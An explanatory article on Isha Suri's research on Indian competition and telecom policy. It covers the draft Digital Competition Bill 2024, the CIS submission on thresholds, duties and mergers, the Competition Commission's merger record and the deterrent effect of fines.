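# Isha Suri on AI market concentration and competition policy in India

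## Who Isha Suri is and the rules she writes about

Isha Suri is a technology-policy researcher who writes on competition law, telecommunications and digital regulation in India. She has published most of her work through the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit research organisation. In her writing on competition, she asks whether Indian law can restrain Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which she and her co-authors call Big Tech. In her most recent work on the subject, from 2025, she examines how far Indian startups depend on those companies, including for AI. She has written nearly all of this work with others, most often with Abhineet Nayyar, an engineer by training and a former fellow at CIS.

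### Career and publications

Krishna's *CIS Team* lists Suri as a Research Lead whose fields are telecom policy, competition law, internet governance, intellectual property, and privacy and data protection. She has a law degree from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, where she specialised in intellectual property, and a degree in electrical engineering. The staff page, dated 28 June 2024, is the most recent dated page that gives her post, so it is unclear whether she still held it in late 2026. CIS was still publishing new work by her in April 2025.

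The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) has offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi and works on subjects including digital accessibility, open-source software, privacy and telecom reform. CIS states on its website that the views published there belong to the individual authors, and that it shares them only where it says so or a reader can reasonably infer it. The views in Suri's articles and explainers are therefore her own and her co-authors'. A formal submission to a ministry with the organisation's name on the cover is closer to a CIS position.

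Her main publications, in order of date, are these:

- March 2022: Suri and Song (2022), in *Comments and Recommendations to the TRAI Consultation on Telecommunication Infrastructure Sharing*, a joint submission by CIS and Mozilla, support "use-it-or-share-it" rules for radio spectrum. (The cover gives this date, but the regulator's file name points to March 2023.)
- October 2022: Kathuria and Suri (2022) write in the Indian Express about spectrum and the rural digital divide.
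- January 2024: Kathuria and Suri, in *How the Telecom Act undermines personal liberties*, ask whether India's telecom regulator is independent enough to protect citizens.
- May 2024: Nayyar, Suri and Bedi (2024), in *Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*, respond to the government's proposed rules for large digital companies.
- June 2024: Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence*, a guide that Suri co-wrote, explain to diplomats and engineers how countries and companies settle AI standards.
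- 2024: Arindrajit Basu and Suri compare data governance in India and the European Union, in partnership with university centres in Tilburg and Delhi.
- 2024: Nayyar and Suri, in *Combinations and Competition*, which the Centre for Internet and Society published, argue that the draft Bill must account for digital mergers.
- October 2024: Nayyar and Suri (2024), in *Tying and Bundling*, explain to lay readers how a company can use one product to push another.
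- Late 2024: Nayyar and Suri write a companion explainer on predatory pricing, which asks when a discount becomes anti-competitive.
- March 2025: Suri and four CIS colleagues comment on the government's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules.
- April 2025: Nayyar and Suri publish *How Concentration Kills Innovation*, the startup study, which the Centre for Internet and Society describes as a round table on investing and innovating "in the Age of Big Tech".

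The AI standards guide has more to do with competition than its title suggests. The Australian foreign ministry paid for the guide, which CIS wrote with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It defines a technical standard as a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that guides how people design or use a product. Hogeveen and colleagues argue that standards are political because the people who write them bring their own interests, though engineers often call standards apolitical. They say some companies want their own practices or patented technologies to become the standard. A company that succeeds can oblige its rivals to build on its technology.

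### Telecom regulation and the independence of regulators

Suri wrote her telecom articles with Rajat Kathuria, a professor of economics and dean at the Shiv Nadar Institution of Eminence. Their 2022 article discussed a draft telecommunications law that compared radio spectrum to *aatma*, the soul in Hindu scripture, which has no physical form and is present everywhere. They replied that spectrum, unlike the soul, has always had a price. It is also useless on its own, because an operator must combine it with other infrastructure, which costs nearly twice as much to build in remote areas and earns far less there.

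In their 2024 article, Kathuria and Suri ask who will check the government's power under the newly passed Telecommunications Act, 2023. They start with the history of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). Private companies entered the market in the 1990s while the state-owned operator was "both player and referee", and the lawsuits that followed led the government to create TRAI. It later dissolved the first TRAI, which in their view confirmed that the government was in charge, and the regulator has rarely challenged the government since. A separate tribunal now hears disputes, but Kathuria and Suri argue that the separation of powers in telecom exists mostly on paper. Much of the law consists of delegated rules, which let ministers intervene with little resistance.

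They then describe what the new Act allows. Its definition of a telecommunication service is broad enough to include WhatsApp and Gmail. Officials can demand messages in an "intelligible format", which a company cannot supply if only the sender and recipient can decrypt them. The government can suspend internet services without the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in its *Anuradha Bhasin* judgment, such as checking that the suspension is proportionate and looking for less intrusive measures. Only senior government officials sit on the committee that oversees interception, whereas in the United Kingdom a judicial commissioner must approve an interception warrant.

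This argument rests mostly on institutional design. The article cites only one piece of research on actual misuse, from 2021, in which Vrinda Bhandari and others found that many orders on public-order grounds would not qualify as legal. Kathuria and Suri call the separation of powers necessary for sound institutions, but not a cure for everything. The concern applies well beyond telecom, because any law that gives a regulator wide powers over private companies raises the question of who controls the regulator. The 2024 submission on the draft competition Bill has a chapter on the powers of the central government.

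### What the Competition Act forbids and when the regulator can act

India passed its first competition law in 1969 and its modern one, the Competition Act, in 2002. According to a 2025 report by a committee of India's Parliament, the Act does three things. It addresses anti-competitive agreements, such as a pact between rivals to fix prices. It forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, though dominance itself is lawful. It also regulates "combinations", the Indian term for mergers, acquisitions and investments large enough that the companies must notify the regulator.

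That regulator is the Competition Commission of India (CCI). Ali (2025), in *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India*, summarises its job as promoting and sustaining competition and preventing practices that harm it. Constitutional challenges kept the CCI from working until 2009, according to the legal scholar Vikas Kathuria (not Suri's co-author). A complaint that Google favoured its own services reached the CCI as early as 2012, and complaints about e-commerce, ride-hailing, social media and app stores followed.

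In abuse cases the CCI works ex-post, acting after a company has harmed competition. The alternative is ex-ante regulation, under which certain large companies must follow fixed rules before anyone proves harm. Suri and Nayyar's slides for *Digital Markets and India* list this comparison first among the six topics of a public event on the draft Bill.

For example, a music app might charge 120 rupees a month through an app store, which takes a commission, and 100 rupees on its own website. The store's owner might forbid the app to tell users about the lower price. Lawyers call this restriction anti-steering.

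Under ex-post enforcement, the music company complains to the CCI. Before it can order a change, the CCI has to define the relevant market, establish that the store dominates it, investigate the ban, hear the owner's defence and find an abuse. The owner can then go to court. The CCI took this route against Google's Play Store. Google defended one of its store policies as a security measure, but the CCI ruled that the policy was an abuse of dominance because the Play Store controls app distribution on more than 90% of India's Android devices. This account of the case comes from *The CCI's arbitrary scrutiny is jeopardising India's global tech hub dreams*, an Outlook Business opinion piece hostile to the ruling.

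Under the draft Bill's ex-ante rules, the CCI would first designate the store's owner as a Systemically Significant Digital Enterprise (SSDE), a company large enough to have special duties. One of these, according to GWU Competition Lab's *Overview of India's Digital Competition Bill, 2024*, is not to stop business users from promoting offers to their customers or directing them elsewhere. The CCI would need to show that the ban existed, but not that it had damaged competition. The owner could still argue that the restriction was integral to the service.

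The ex-ante route is quicker because the regulator doesn't have to assess a practice's effect on competition, and critics object to it for the same reason. Outlook Business gives the example of Google Pay, the payment app that the CCI accused Google of favouring on its Play Store. A rival, PhonePe, still leads the Indian market, because the national payments system, UPI, works across apps and lets users switch freely. An ex-post inquiry can take this into account, while a flat ban on favouring one's own products leaves much less room to do so.

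The CCI's record counts against this. Kathuria describes two ways digital cases went wrong under the 2002 Act. In some cases, the company was not "dominant" in the traditional legal sense, so the CCI could not act against it. In others, the investigation and the court challenges took too long for a timely remedy. He reports that the CCI itself recognised the limits of its powers and asked the government for ex-ante tools.

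### Network effects, and why delay matters

Slow proceedings do more damage in digital markets than in other markets because of network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it.

Suppose messaging service A has 90 users and service B has 10. A newcomer values each person she can reach at one rupee, and she thinks B is the better product by 20 rupees. A is worth 90 rupees to her and B is worth 10 + 20 = 30, so she joins A. For the next newcomer, A is worth 91 rupees and B is still worth 30. B's existing users have the same reason to leave, because B is worth 9 + 20 = 29 rupees to each of them and they could reach 90 people on A.

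If the 100 users had been split evenly, the newcomer would have compared 50 rupees for A with 70 for B and chosen B. B attracts newcomers and grows if it has more than 40 users, and shrinks if it has fewer, even though its quality doesn't change. Economists call this movement towards a single winner "tipping".

Tipping is also hard to undo. If all 100 people were on B, each could reach 99 others and enjoy the better product, for a value of 119 rupees, compared with 89 for a user of A today. Everyone would gain, but a person who switches to B alone gets only 30, so nobody goes first. The same logic applies to app stores, where users go to the store with the most apps and developers write for the store with the most users.

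The illustration is simplified. People use several services at once, and a law requiring A and B to exchange messages would remove A's advantage, much as UPI does in payments. Without such a link, a fine imposed five years after the market has tipped does not change the calculations above. Nayyar draws this conclusion in *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (The India Forum, 2026), which he wrote alone after leaving CIS. He argues that by the time an ex-post investigation ends, consolidation is largely complete and fines have little effect on the winner.

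### From the 2022 parliamentary report to the draft Bill

In 2019, before Indian officials came to think that network effects called for a new law, a government review committee considered writing the term into the Competition Act and decided against it. Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025) recounts that the committee considered the Act "inclusive in nature" and thought it already gave the CCI enough flexibility to weigh such factors. The committee had a point about the CCI's legal powers, but being allowed to consider network effects does not speed up a case.

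Speed was what troubled Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance, which published its 53rd report, on Big Tech, in December 2022. According to Business Today's *India's proposed digital competition framework* (2024), the committee found that digital markets change so fast that the existing law might not deal with large companies' conduct in time, and it called for a new law to restrict certain leading players. It listed ten anti-competitive practices:

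- anti-steering
- self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products
- tying and bundling
- the use of business customers' data to compete against them
- deep discounting
- exclusive deals
- biased search rankings
- restrictions on third-party apps
- unfair advertising policies
- acquisitions that remove rivals

In February 2023 the Ministry of Corporate Affairs set up the Committee on Digital Competition Law (CDCL) to decide whether India needed such a law and to draft one. Business Standard's *Digital regulation* reports that the committee's 16 members deliberated for more than a year. Kathuria suggests that the government was responding not only to the CCI's difficulties but also to the weak bargaining position of Indian startups, several of which had taken Big Tech platforms to the CCI over app-store billing and search results. The CDCL itself reasoned that digital markets tend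 towards concentration and that competition cases take too long to stop them from tipping.

The CDCL published its report in March 2024 together with the draft Digital Competition Bill. The draft builds on nine anti-competitive practices, by Nayyar and Suri's count. Acquisitions had been dropped, and CIS made their absence one of the main complaints in its submission two months later. The Bill had still not reached Parliament in May 2026. By August the ministry was working on a revised version, according to *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a paper from the technology-industry lobby group CCIA.

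## The draft Digital Competition Bill: what she supported and what she wanted changed

### How the draft Bill would have worked

The draft Bill covered only companies that provide a core digital service, a type of service that the CDCL thought prone to concentration. CCIA lists nine such services: search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, cloud services, advertising services and "online intermediation services", which include app stores and online marketplaces. The central government could update the list as new services emerged, according to IMPRI's *India’s Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*.

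Each company would then have compared its size with two sets of thresholds. One set measured financial strength, and a company needed to reach only one of four figures:

- turnover in India of Rs 4,000 crore (a crore is 10 million, so this is about $480 million)
- global turnover of $30 billion
- gross merchandise value in India, the total value of what people buy through the platform, of Rs 16,000 crore (about $1.9 billion)
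- global market capitalisation of $75 billion

The other set measured reach. A company met it if it had at least 10 million end users in India or 10,000 business users, such as sellers and app developers.

Suppose shoppers buy goods worth Rs 20,000 crore a year through a marketplace that keeps a 10% commission. Its turnover is Rs 2,000 crore, half the turnover threshold, but the value of the goods is above the separate Rs 16,000 crore threshold. The marketplace therefore qualifies if 10 million people shop there.

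A company that met both tests had to report this to the CCI, which would designate it as an SSDE. The CCI could also designate a company below the thresholds after weighing 16 factors, which Coniglio (2026) lists in *Comments to Management Development Institute*, a filing for the think tank ITIF. They include network effects, barriers to entry, users' dependence on the company, "social obligations and social costs", and anything else the CCI considers relevant.

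An SSDE would then have duties such as dealing fairly and openly with its users and not favouring its own products. The CCI would write detailed rules for each core digital service. It would have three years to open an inquiry into a suspected breach, and could do so even if the company or its conduct was outside India. The maximum fine would be 10% of global turnover.

### The case for acting in advance

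The public consultation on the draft ran from 12 March to 15 May 2024, and Nayyar and colleagues dated their submission 15 May. The third author, Pallavi Bedi, was also a researcher at CIS. Like the CDCL, they supported the move to ex-ante rules because competition cases are slow. They added that other countries were also moving towards such rules, and that similar rules across borders would make global investigations more consistent and lower the cost of doing business.

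They cite one example of a slow CCI case but give no figures on how long CCI cases last. Delhi Vyapar Mahasangh, a traders' association, complained about deep discounts and preferential listings on Flipkart and Amazon. The CCI ordered an investigation in January 2020. Two courts refused to halt it, and the case was still open when the submission was filed more than four years later.

The CDCL took all nine services on its list from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Union's ex-ante law for large platforms, so a critic could fairly ask whether they cause the same problems in India. Nayyar and colleagues answer with Indian cases. In 2022 the CCI found that Google had used its position in Android app stores to protect its position in search. In early 2024 Google removed more than 200 Indian apps over its payment rules, then partly reversed the decision.

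They also explain why YouTube belongs on the list, although its viewers gain little directly from other viewers. Viewers and video makers attract each other, as users and developers do in an app store. In 2021 YouTube began placing advertisements on all kinds of videos, including those by small creators outside its partner programme, who earned nothing from the advertisements.

This evidence is strong for app stores, where the CCI had already ruled. The finding that four in five Indian internet users watch YouTube shows that it is popular, but not that viewers and creators lack alternatives. The submission has no comparable Indian evidence for cloud services, browsers or advertising. It still recommends adding virtual assistants to the list.

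### Thresholds for each service

Nayyar and colleagues asked the CDCL to explain its Rs 16,000 crore threshold for gross merchandise value. The committee had given some reasoning for its other financial thresholds but none for this one, and the DMA has no equivalent measure. Nayyar and colleagues cited a figure of over $15 billion in 2022 for marketplaces such as Amazon India and Flipkart, roughly eight times the threshold, so a company could be far smaller than the market leaders and still qualify.

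They also wanted the CCI to set separate thresholds for each core digital service. Services differ so much in structure that identical thresholds could miss a company that dominates one of them, according to Nayyar (2024) in *Summary of Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*, a shorter version that Suri reviewed. For instance, ten million users would be few for an Indian messaging app, but a cloud company could matter a great deal with far fewer customers.

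The CDCL had considered separate thresholds but thought them too difficult for the CCI to calculate. As a compromise, the submission proposed starting with the uniform figures and replacing them over time. The draft already provided for a review every three years, and the CCI could use market studies and public consultations to prepare for it. This is workable, though it gives more work to a regulator that the same authors describe as short of staff.

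### Duties written into the Act

Nayyar and colleagues wanted the CCI to have less discretion over an SSDE's duties. The draft let the CCI vary them according to the nature of the market, the number of users and "such other factors as it deems fit". They objected to that phrase and asked for the Act itself to list mandatory duties for each service, as the DMA does. They also wanted the Act to define when a practice is "integral" to a service and so defensible. They argued that vague duties make regulation unpredictable and compliance poor. They still wanted broad consultation on the details, held before the Bill passed.

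This is in tension with their introduction, where they praise the draft for relying on principles and for letting the CCI adapt obligations to different services. Putting a duty in an Act rather than a regulation makes it harder to weaken but also harder to update.

Nayyar and colleagues also objected that no duty expressly mentions deep discounting or biased search rankings, two of the draft's nine practices. The CCI would have to read them into section 10, which requires "fair, non-discriminatory and transparent" dealing. They agreed with the CDCL that no list of practices could be complete, but did not think this justified leaving out the known ones. In their view, section 10 could stay as a catch-all, and the government could propose amendments as new practices appeared.

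A duty on discounts would be hard to write, as the CIS authors' later work shows. *Predatory Pricing* (Nayyar and Suri, 2024) describes the practice as a company that dominates a market, or can afford long-term losses, selling a product below its production cost solely to eliminate existing or emerging competitors and regain control of the market. The paper distinguishes this from deep discounting, the popular name for any heavy price cut.

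Suppose a shop pays 1,000 rupees for a kettle and normally sells it for 1,800. At 1,200 rupees the discount is deep, but the shop still makes money. At 800 rupees it loses 200 on each sale, though it may only be clearing old stock. A flat ban on deep discounts would prohibit both prices. A ban on predatory pricing alone would require the CCI to examine costs and motives case by case, which is the slow work the CDCL hoped to avoid. The submission recommends a specific duty but doesn't suggest wording that would solve this problem.

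Meanwhile, the CCI has turned to its existing powers. Its chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, said in May 2025 that it would use new regulations on measuring costs to assess discounting by e-commerce and rapid-delivery companies, according to Informist's *Deep Discounting Practices* (2025).

### Gig workers and the missing voices

Nayyar and colleagues asked for clarity on whether the draft's definition of "business users" covers gig workers, such as delivery riders, drivers and beauticians who find work through an app. These workers are neither the app's customers nor its sellers in the usual sense. They point out that the definition seems to include gig workers on a plain reading, but its reliance on the DMA suggests that the CDCL had only sellers in mind. If the definition left gig workers out, they wanted the committee to consult these workers and reflect their interests in the Bill.

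Their example is Urban Company, an app for home services such as haircuts and plumbing. It also sells products and often pushes its workers to buy them. Some women on the platform alleged that the company deducted money for products they had never ordered. If these workers counted as business users and the company were large enough to be an SSDE, a rule against tying one product to another might protect them.

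The submission also criticises the CDCL's choice of stakeholders. Technology startups, Big Tech companies and industry bodies made over 20 of the 29 stakeholder submissions in the committee's report. Nayyar's summary says "nearly 20", but the government's list of 11 companies and 12 industry bodies supports the higher figure. A minister gave Parliament that list in a reply included in TaxGuru's *Digital Competition Bill* (2025).

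The same list also weakens their claim that business users were largely absent. Five of the 12 industry bodies represent traders, hotels, restaurants, newspapers or digital news publishers, many of which depend on platforms to reach customers. The complaint is better supported for gig workers and consumers, because the list has no union or consumer group. More than 100 respondents, including CIS and the consumer group CUTS International, took part in the 2024 consultation, but the names given to Parliament still include no gig workers' union.

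### Ministers and other regulators

Under the Competition Act, 2002, the central government can give the CCI binding directions on policy, except on technical and administrative matters. The draft Bill kept this power but dropped the exception without explanation. Nayyar and colleagues wanted the exception restored. They argued that identifying core digital services, setting thresholds and defining markets are technical tasks, and that the government should not have the sole power to decide them. Suri and Rajat Kathuria had raised the same concern about the telecom regulator four months earlier.

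The authors also expected the CCI's work to overlap with that of the Data Protection Board, because data matters to both privacy and competition. The CCI had recommended channels of communication with the telecom and data regulators in an earlier market study, but nobody had formalised them. The authors asked for formal guidelines and offered two models. In the United Kingdom, four regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The DMA provides for a high-level group of European bodies for telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer protection and broadcasting.

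The authors questioned the omission of mergers and asked why the CCI should have only three years to start an inquiry when the DMA sets five-year limits for penalties.

### Objections to ex-ante rules

Many critics say India already has the powers it needs. CCIA, which lobbies for technology companies, argues that the 2002 Act lets the CCI remedy abuse on the basis of evidence, whereas the Bill would impose rules on some companies but not on their direct competitors. This view also has support outside industry. CUTS International, which the CIS authors had wanted the CDCL to consult, studied cloud services in 2026 and concluded that existing law could deal with most concerns there. The Pioneer's *CUTS urges CCI, Govt to probe anti-competitive practices in cloud markets* (2026) reports that the group also suggested an investigation into software licensing, so it evidently saw problems in the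 market and wanted the CCI to use its existing powers.

The submission replies that the old process is too slow. But it also says that the CCI lacks staff, and it doesn't consider how much faster ordinary cases might move if the government filled the vacancies. That question is directly relevant to whether India needs a new law. NLU Delhi (2026) analysed 68 CCI orders on digital markets from 2014 to 2026 to examine whether the present framework is sufficient and to inform recommendations on stronger enforcement.

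A second group of critics doubts that there is a market failure to correct. Coniglio reviews all nine services and finds no market failure in any of them. He notes that OpenAI reported its share of search rising from about 6% to 12% in six months, and that Indian companies such as Yotta and Reliance Jio compete in cloud services. He adds that when India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians spent up to 60% more time on Facebook and 25% more on Instagram, which suggests that the three had competed for the same users. The increase does suggest this, but the ban also removed TikTok as a competitor in India. Coniglio bases his general claim that India's digital markets are healthy on a report from a research centre named after Prosus, a technology investor that responded to the 2024 consultation.

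The CIS authors can cite the CCI's rulings as a good answer on app stores, but their answer on cloud services and browsers is weaker. Their submission dates from May 2024, so it could not address how AI has since changed search.

The submission says less about practices that help consumers. Bhandari (2025), in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, points out that many of the nine practices can also benefit competition, so regulators usually judge them case by case. A platform that builds its own map or payment service into its search results favours itself, but may save users time. The submission cites CCI cases in which tying and anti-steering raised concerns, but doesn't discuss cases where such conduct is useful. The narrower wording it requests would also leave the CCI less freedom to allow for such cases.

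Indian companies objected to the cost of compliance. Zomato, Swiggy and Oyo opposed the draft, as did the American companies, and critics warned that the thresholds could catch Indian startups. The Week's *India's Digital Competition Bill a threat to tech innovation* (2026) argues that a fixed ceiling discourages investors from funding challengers, since success would bring extra regulation. Separate thresholds for each service could reduce this risk, but the submission doesn't estimate what the duties would cost. But one group of Indian startups told the ministry that the need for ex-ante rules "remains as urgent as ever", according to Storyboard18's *Indian startups urge MCA to ensure transparency in digital competition market study*.

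### What happened to the draft

Published accounts disagree on when the government withdrew the draft. Moneycontrol's *Centre mulling to drop ‘ex-ante’ regulations from revised Digital Competition Bill* (2025) gives September 2024, while Bhandari called it "recently withdrawn" in August 2025. The government's replies in Parliament don't support either date. TaxGuru's *Current Status of the Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025) reports that the ministry said on 21 July 2025 that it was still examining comments. Trilegal's *Digital Tug of law* (2025) adds that the ministry was waiting for the views of the electronics and IT ministry.

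On 19 August 2025 Harsh Malhotra, the junior minister for corporate affairs, told the upper house that the ministry had examined the comments and wanted evidence from market studies before going further. He did not mention withdrawing the Bill. Because it had never reached Parliament, the government could shelve it without any formal step.

Malhotra also listed the main suggestions the ministry had received, which were to reconsider ex-ante regulation itself, the thresholds, the list of services, and the duties on data and on tying. Respondents said the thresholds would wrongly cover some companies and miss others, which matched the CIS submission. But the suggestion to reconsider ex-ante regulation, the central question, conflicted with the submission.

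In November 2025 the ministry launched a market study of the thresholds and the list of services (Patel, 2025, *Betting on Digital Competition Bill, Indian ministry launches study to test scope*). The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, began the work in mid-2026. CCIA says the institute's questionnaires are mostly about where to set the thresholds, with little on whether India needs ex-ante rules at all. The options for turnover in India range from Rs 5,000 crore to between Rs 30,000 crore and Rs 50,000 crore. For end users, they range from 10 million to between 250 million and 500 million.

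Higher thresholds would exempt most Indian platforms. CCIA, citing press reports, says this is the aim and calls it discrimination against American companies. Coniglio asks for low thresholds for the same reason, and warns that high ones could prompt a US trade investigation. The figures that Suri and her co-authors questioned are under review again, but the questionnaire asks for one value per measure, not a separate threshold for each service.

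Reports in 2026 differ on how close a new Bill is. In July, Business Today's *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* described the Bill as "on the backburner" and said the CCI was planning its own market study. In August, CCIA expected the ministry's study to finish around October, with a revised Bill possible in December 2026 or February 2027. As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have published the study's findings or a new draft. Parliament's ten-day winter session begins on 21 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*.

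## Mergers, fines and the capacity of the Competition Commission

The CDCL left mergers out of the draft Bill because it thought a 2023 amendment to the Competition Act had already dealt with them. In *Combinations and Competition*, published in August 2024, Nayyar and Suri call this justification "only partial". They argue that the amendment brings more digital deals to the CCI but gives it no guidance on how to judge them.

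### How a deal reaches the CCI

Until 2024 the thresholds for notifying the CCI of a deal were based only on assets and turnover. According to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026), one current test is whether the companies' combined Indian assets exceed Rs 10,000 crore or their combined Indian turnover exceeds Rs 30,000 crore. After notifying a deal, the companies must wait for the CCI to review it. *Merger Control 2026* (Choukse, Bali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CCI has 30 days to form a first view, and that a deal counts as approved if there is no decision within 150 days. The CCI can approve a deal, approve it with changes or block it.

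Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 never went through this process because it fell below the thresholds, which at the time counted only assets and revenue. A messaging service can have a huge number of users but little of either.

The 2023 amendment added a test based on price, which took effect on 10 September 2024. Companies must now notify the CCI of a deal worth more than Rs 2,000 crore (about $240 million) if the business they are buying has "substantial business operations in India". The CCI's regulations measure this by users, subscribers, data or revenue. The test would almost certainly have covered Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, because the price was more than 50 times the threshold and WhatsApp already had many Indian users.

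### Judging a digital merger

To decide whether a deal is harmful, a regulator needs a theory of harm, an account of how the deal would damage competition. If two competitors merge, customers lose a choice. If a manufacturer buys its supplier, it may cut off supplies to rival manufacturers. When the companies are neither competitors nor trading partners, regulators have usually been lenient and mainly asked whether the merged company would force customers to take both products. Nayyar and Suri argue that this approach is too narrow for digital markets, where a company can carry users and data from one business to another.

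Their main example is platform envelopment, in which a platform that dominates one market enters a second through a merger or acquisition, then bundles its existing service with the new one. Suppose the leading payment app has 50 million users, and a chat company with 200 million users buys a small rival payment app and builds it into its chat app. If a quarter of the chat users try the rival, it will have as many users as the leader, whether or not it is any better, and network effects will no longer protect the leader.

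Nayyar and Suri apply this to Google, drawing on work by Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla. Google entered the market for mobile operating systems by bundling Android with Google Search. It collected data from users of both, earned money from the data through advertising and used that money to fund Android. Competitors could not fund an operating system in the same way, which contributed to Android's eventual dominance.

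The example illustrates envelopment well, but it is less useful for judging what a merger regulator could have done. Google did the bundling after it bought Android, so a regulator would have had to predict both the strategy and its success. It would also have had to weigh the benefit to phone makers of an operating system without a licence fee.

Nayyar and Suri only briefly mention a better example for their central claim. In 2020 Facebook invested $5.7 billion in Jio, the telecom business of Reliance Industries, partly to connect Jio's shopping service with WhatsApp. The CCI did review this deal and approved it. If the approval was a mistake, the fault lay in the assessment, not the thresholds. But Nayyar and Suri don't examine the CCI's reasoning, so they don't show that it overlooked anything.

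The article opens with the merger of Reliance's and Disney's streaming services, which the CCI approved in 2024. The two services were direct competitors, so analysing the merger requires no new theory. Both had more monthly users in India than Netflix, according to the Standing Committee on Finance's *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India in the Economy* (2025).

The CCI's "green channel" gives some support to their complaint. Since 2019 companies have received automatic approval on the day they file if they have no overlapping, vertical or complementary business in India. Envelopment can work even when the two products are unrelated, so a company could in principle use this route for the kind of deal that worries Nayyar and Suri. However, companies are using the green channel less often. Choukse and colleagues count 19 green channel filings in the year to June 2026, and say that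 companies have grown cautious since the CCI invalidated three earlier filings and fined the investors.

The CCI told the Standing Committee on Finance that it considers the characteristics of digital markets when it applies the Act's ordinary merger criteria. Those criteria include barriers to entry, innovation and the loss of a vigorous competitor, but not network effects or data. The CCI can therefore consider envelopment, but companies can't tell from the criteria how it would do so.

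Nayyar and Suri wanted the CDCL to put merger review into the Bill, or at least wanted the CCI to publish detailed guidelines. The guidelines are one of their most practical proposals because they would not need a new law. Japan's regulator had revised its own guidelines in 2019 to cover network effects and the value of data. In May 2025, the CCI published answers to common questions about mergers. Mondaq's *Indian merger control in 2025* says these clarified when the deal-value test applies and how to assess control of a company, which mostly helps companies decide whether to notify.

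### What the approval figures show

Nayyar and Suri also cite the CCI's merger record as evidence. The CCI reviewed 99 notices in 2022-23 and approved 92. The year before, it reviewed 90 and approved 89. It rejected none of the more than 400 notices it received in five years. Choukse and colleagues confirm that it had never blocked a deal as of mid-2026.

But the CCI can intervene without rejecting a deal. By January 2025 it had approved 1,109 deals unchanged and 31 with modifications, according to the Standing Committee on Finance. Another 75 notices were invalid or withdrawn, and some companies may have withdrawn because they expected trouble. Even so, the CCI required changes in fewer than 3% of the deals it approved. This could mean its reviews are too lenient, or that the law makes companies report many harmless deals.

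Their other comparison is weaker. The consultancy Deloitte counted more than 160 mergers and acquisitions in India in 2022-23, over 36% of them in technology, media and telecoms. Nayyar and Suri attribute most of the difference between this count and the CCI's 99 to the thresholds, and think it reasonable to assume that digital companies with few assets continued to escape review. But the CCI's figure includes investments that fall short of a takeover, while a market estimate can include purchases too small to matter to competition, so the difference doesn't show how many deals escaped review. The 36% is also a share of all the deals Deloitte counted, not of those that companies didn't notify. Someone would have to match the two lists deal by deal to settle the question.

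### The deal-value test in practice

The new deal-value test had not yet taken effect when Nayyar and Suri wrote. It has since added a modest number of cases. According to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Strengthening Merger Oversight in India*, the CCI approved 162 deals between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and companies had notified 20 of them (about 12%) under the test. Choukse and colleagues find that 11 of the 120 deals the CCI reviewed between June 2025 and June 2026 came to it solely because of the test.

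The CCI imposed conditions on two of those 120 deals, so it has not started to intervene more often. This fits Nayyar and Suri's prediction that a wider test alone would not change how the CCI judges mergers. The evidence is weak, though, because filing numbers don't show how many of the additional deals involved digital companies or whether any were harmful.

Members of Parliament worry instead that the threshold is too high. In January 2025 they told the CCI that large corporations were buying small businesses in Tamil Nadu for less than Rs 2,000 crore without review. The CCI replied that a lower threshold would require review of minor deals and raise costs for businesses, particularly small ones. The Standing Committee on Finance included this reply in its August 2025 report but still asked the ministry and the CCI to review the threshold.

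In their submission on the draft Bill, Nayyar and colleagues noted that regulators in China, Brazil and South Korea can review deals below their thresholds, a power the CCI lacked. The DMA requires the largest platforms to report all their planned digital acquisitions, mainly so that officials can follow what they are buying.

### Whether fines deter

In their submission, Nayyar and colleagues agreed with tying the draft Bill's maximum fine to global turnover but saw little evidence that 10% would be enough. They noted that Google had paid more than €8 billion in European competition fines with "hardly any discernible change" in its conduct.

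Their reasoning comes from the economics of deterrence, which compares what a company gains from breaking the rules with the fine it can expect. To use invented figures, suppose a practice earns a company Rs 1,000 crore and there is a 40% chance that a regulator will punish it and win in court. If the fine is Rs 1,500 crore, the expected fine is 40% of that, or Rs 600 crore, so the practice is still profitable. The fine has to exceed Rs 2,500 crore to make the practice unprofitable. If appeals delay payment by five years and the company can earn 10% a year on the money, the fine has to exceed about Rs 4,000 crore.

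Nayyar and colleagues give two main examples of companies treating fines as a business cost. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook a record $5 billion for privacy violations. Facebook had already told investors to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion, and Nayyar and colleagues call the fine small next to its 2018 profit of $22 billion. Nearly a quarter of a year's profit is hard to call small, although Facebook had gained from misusing data for much longer than a year. The FTC also imposed new privacy restrictions. If Facebook's conduct didn't change, as they say, those restrictions failed too, which weakens their case for more orders of that type.

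The other example is a Dutch dispute over payments in dating apps. The regulator fined Apple €5 million for each week it failed to comply with an order to allow other payment methods, and the total reached €50 million. That rate comes to €260 million a year, which is very little for Apple, so the fine's failure doesn't show that a much larger one would also fail.

This evidence is also limited because it includes only the cases in which deterrence failed. When a fine deters a company, there is no violation to count. Nayyar and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which the European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had no assurance that its fines deterred companies. The fines may still have had an effect, since nobody had measured it.

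The submission recommends higher penalties for repeat offenders, and behavioural and structural remedies in addition to fines. A behavioural remedy governs how a company acts, for example by requiring it to let users refuse data sharing. A structural remedy changes what the company owns or which businesses it may combine. One suggestion, taken from the DMA, is a temporary ban on acquiring further core digital services.

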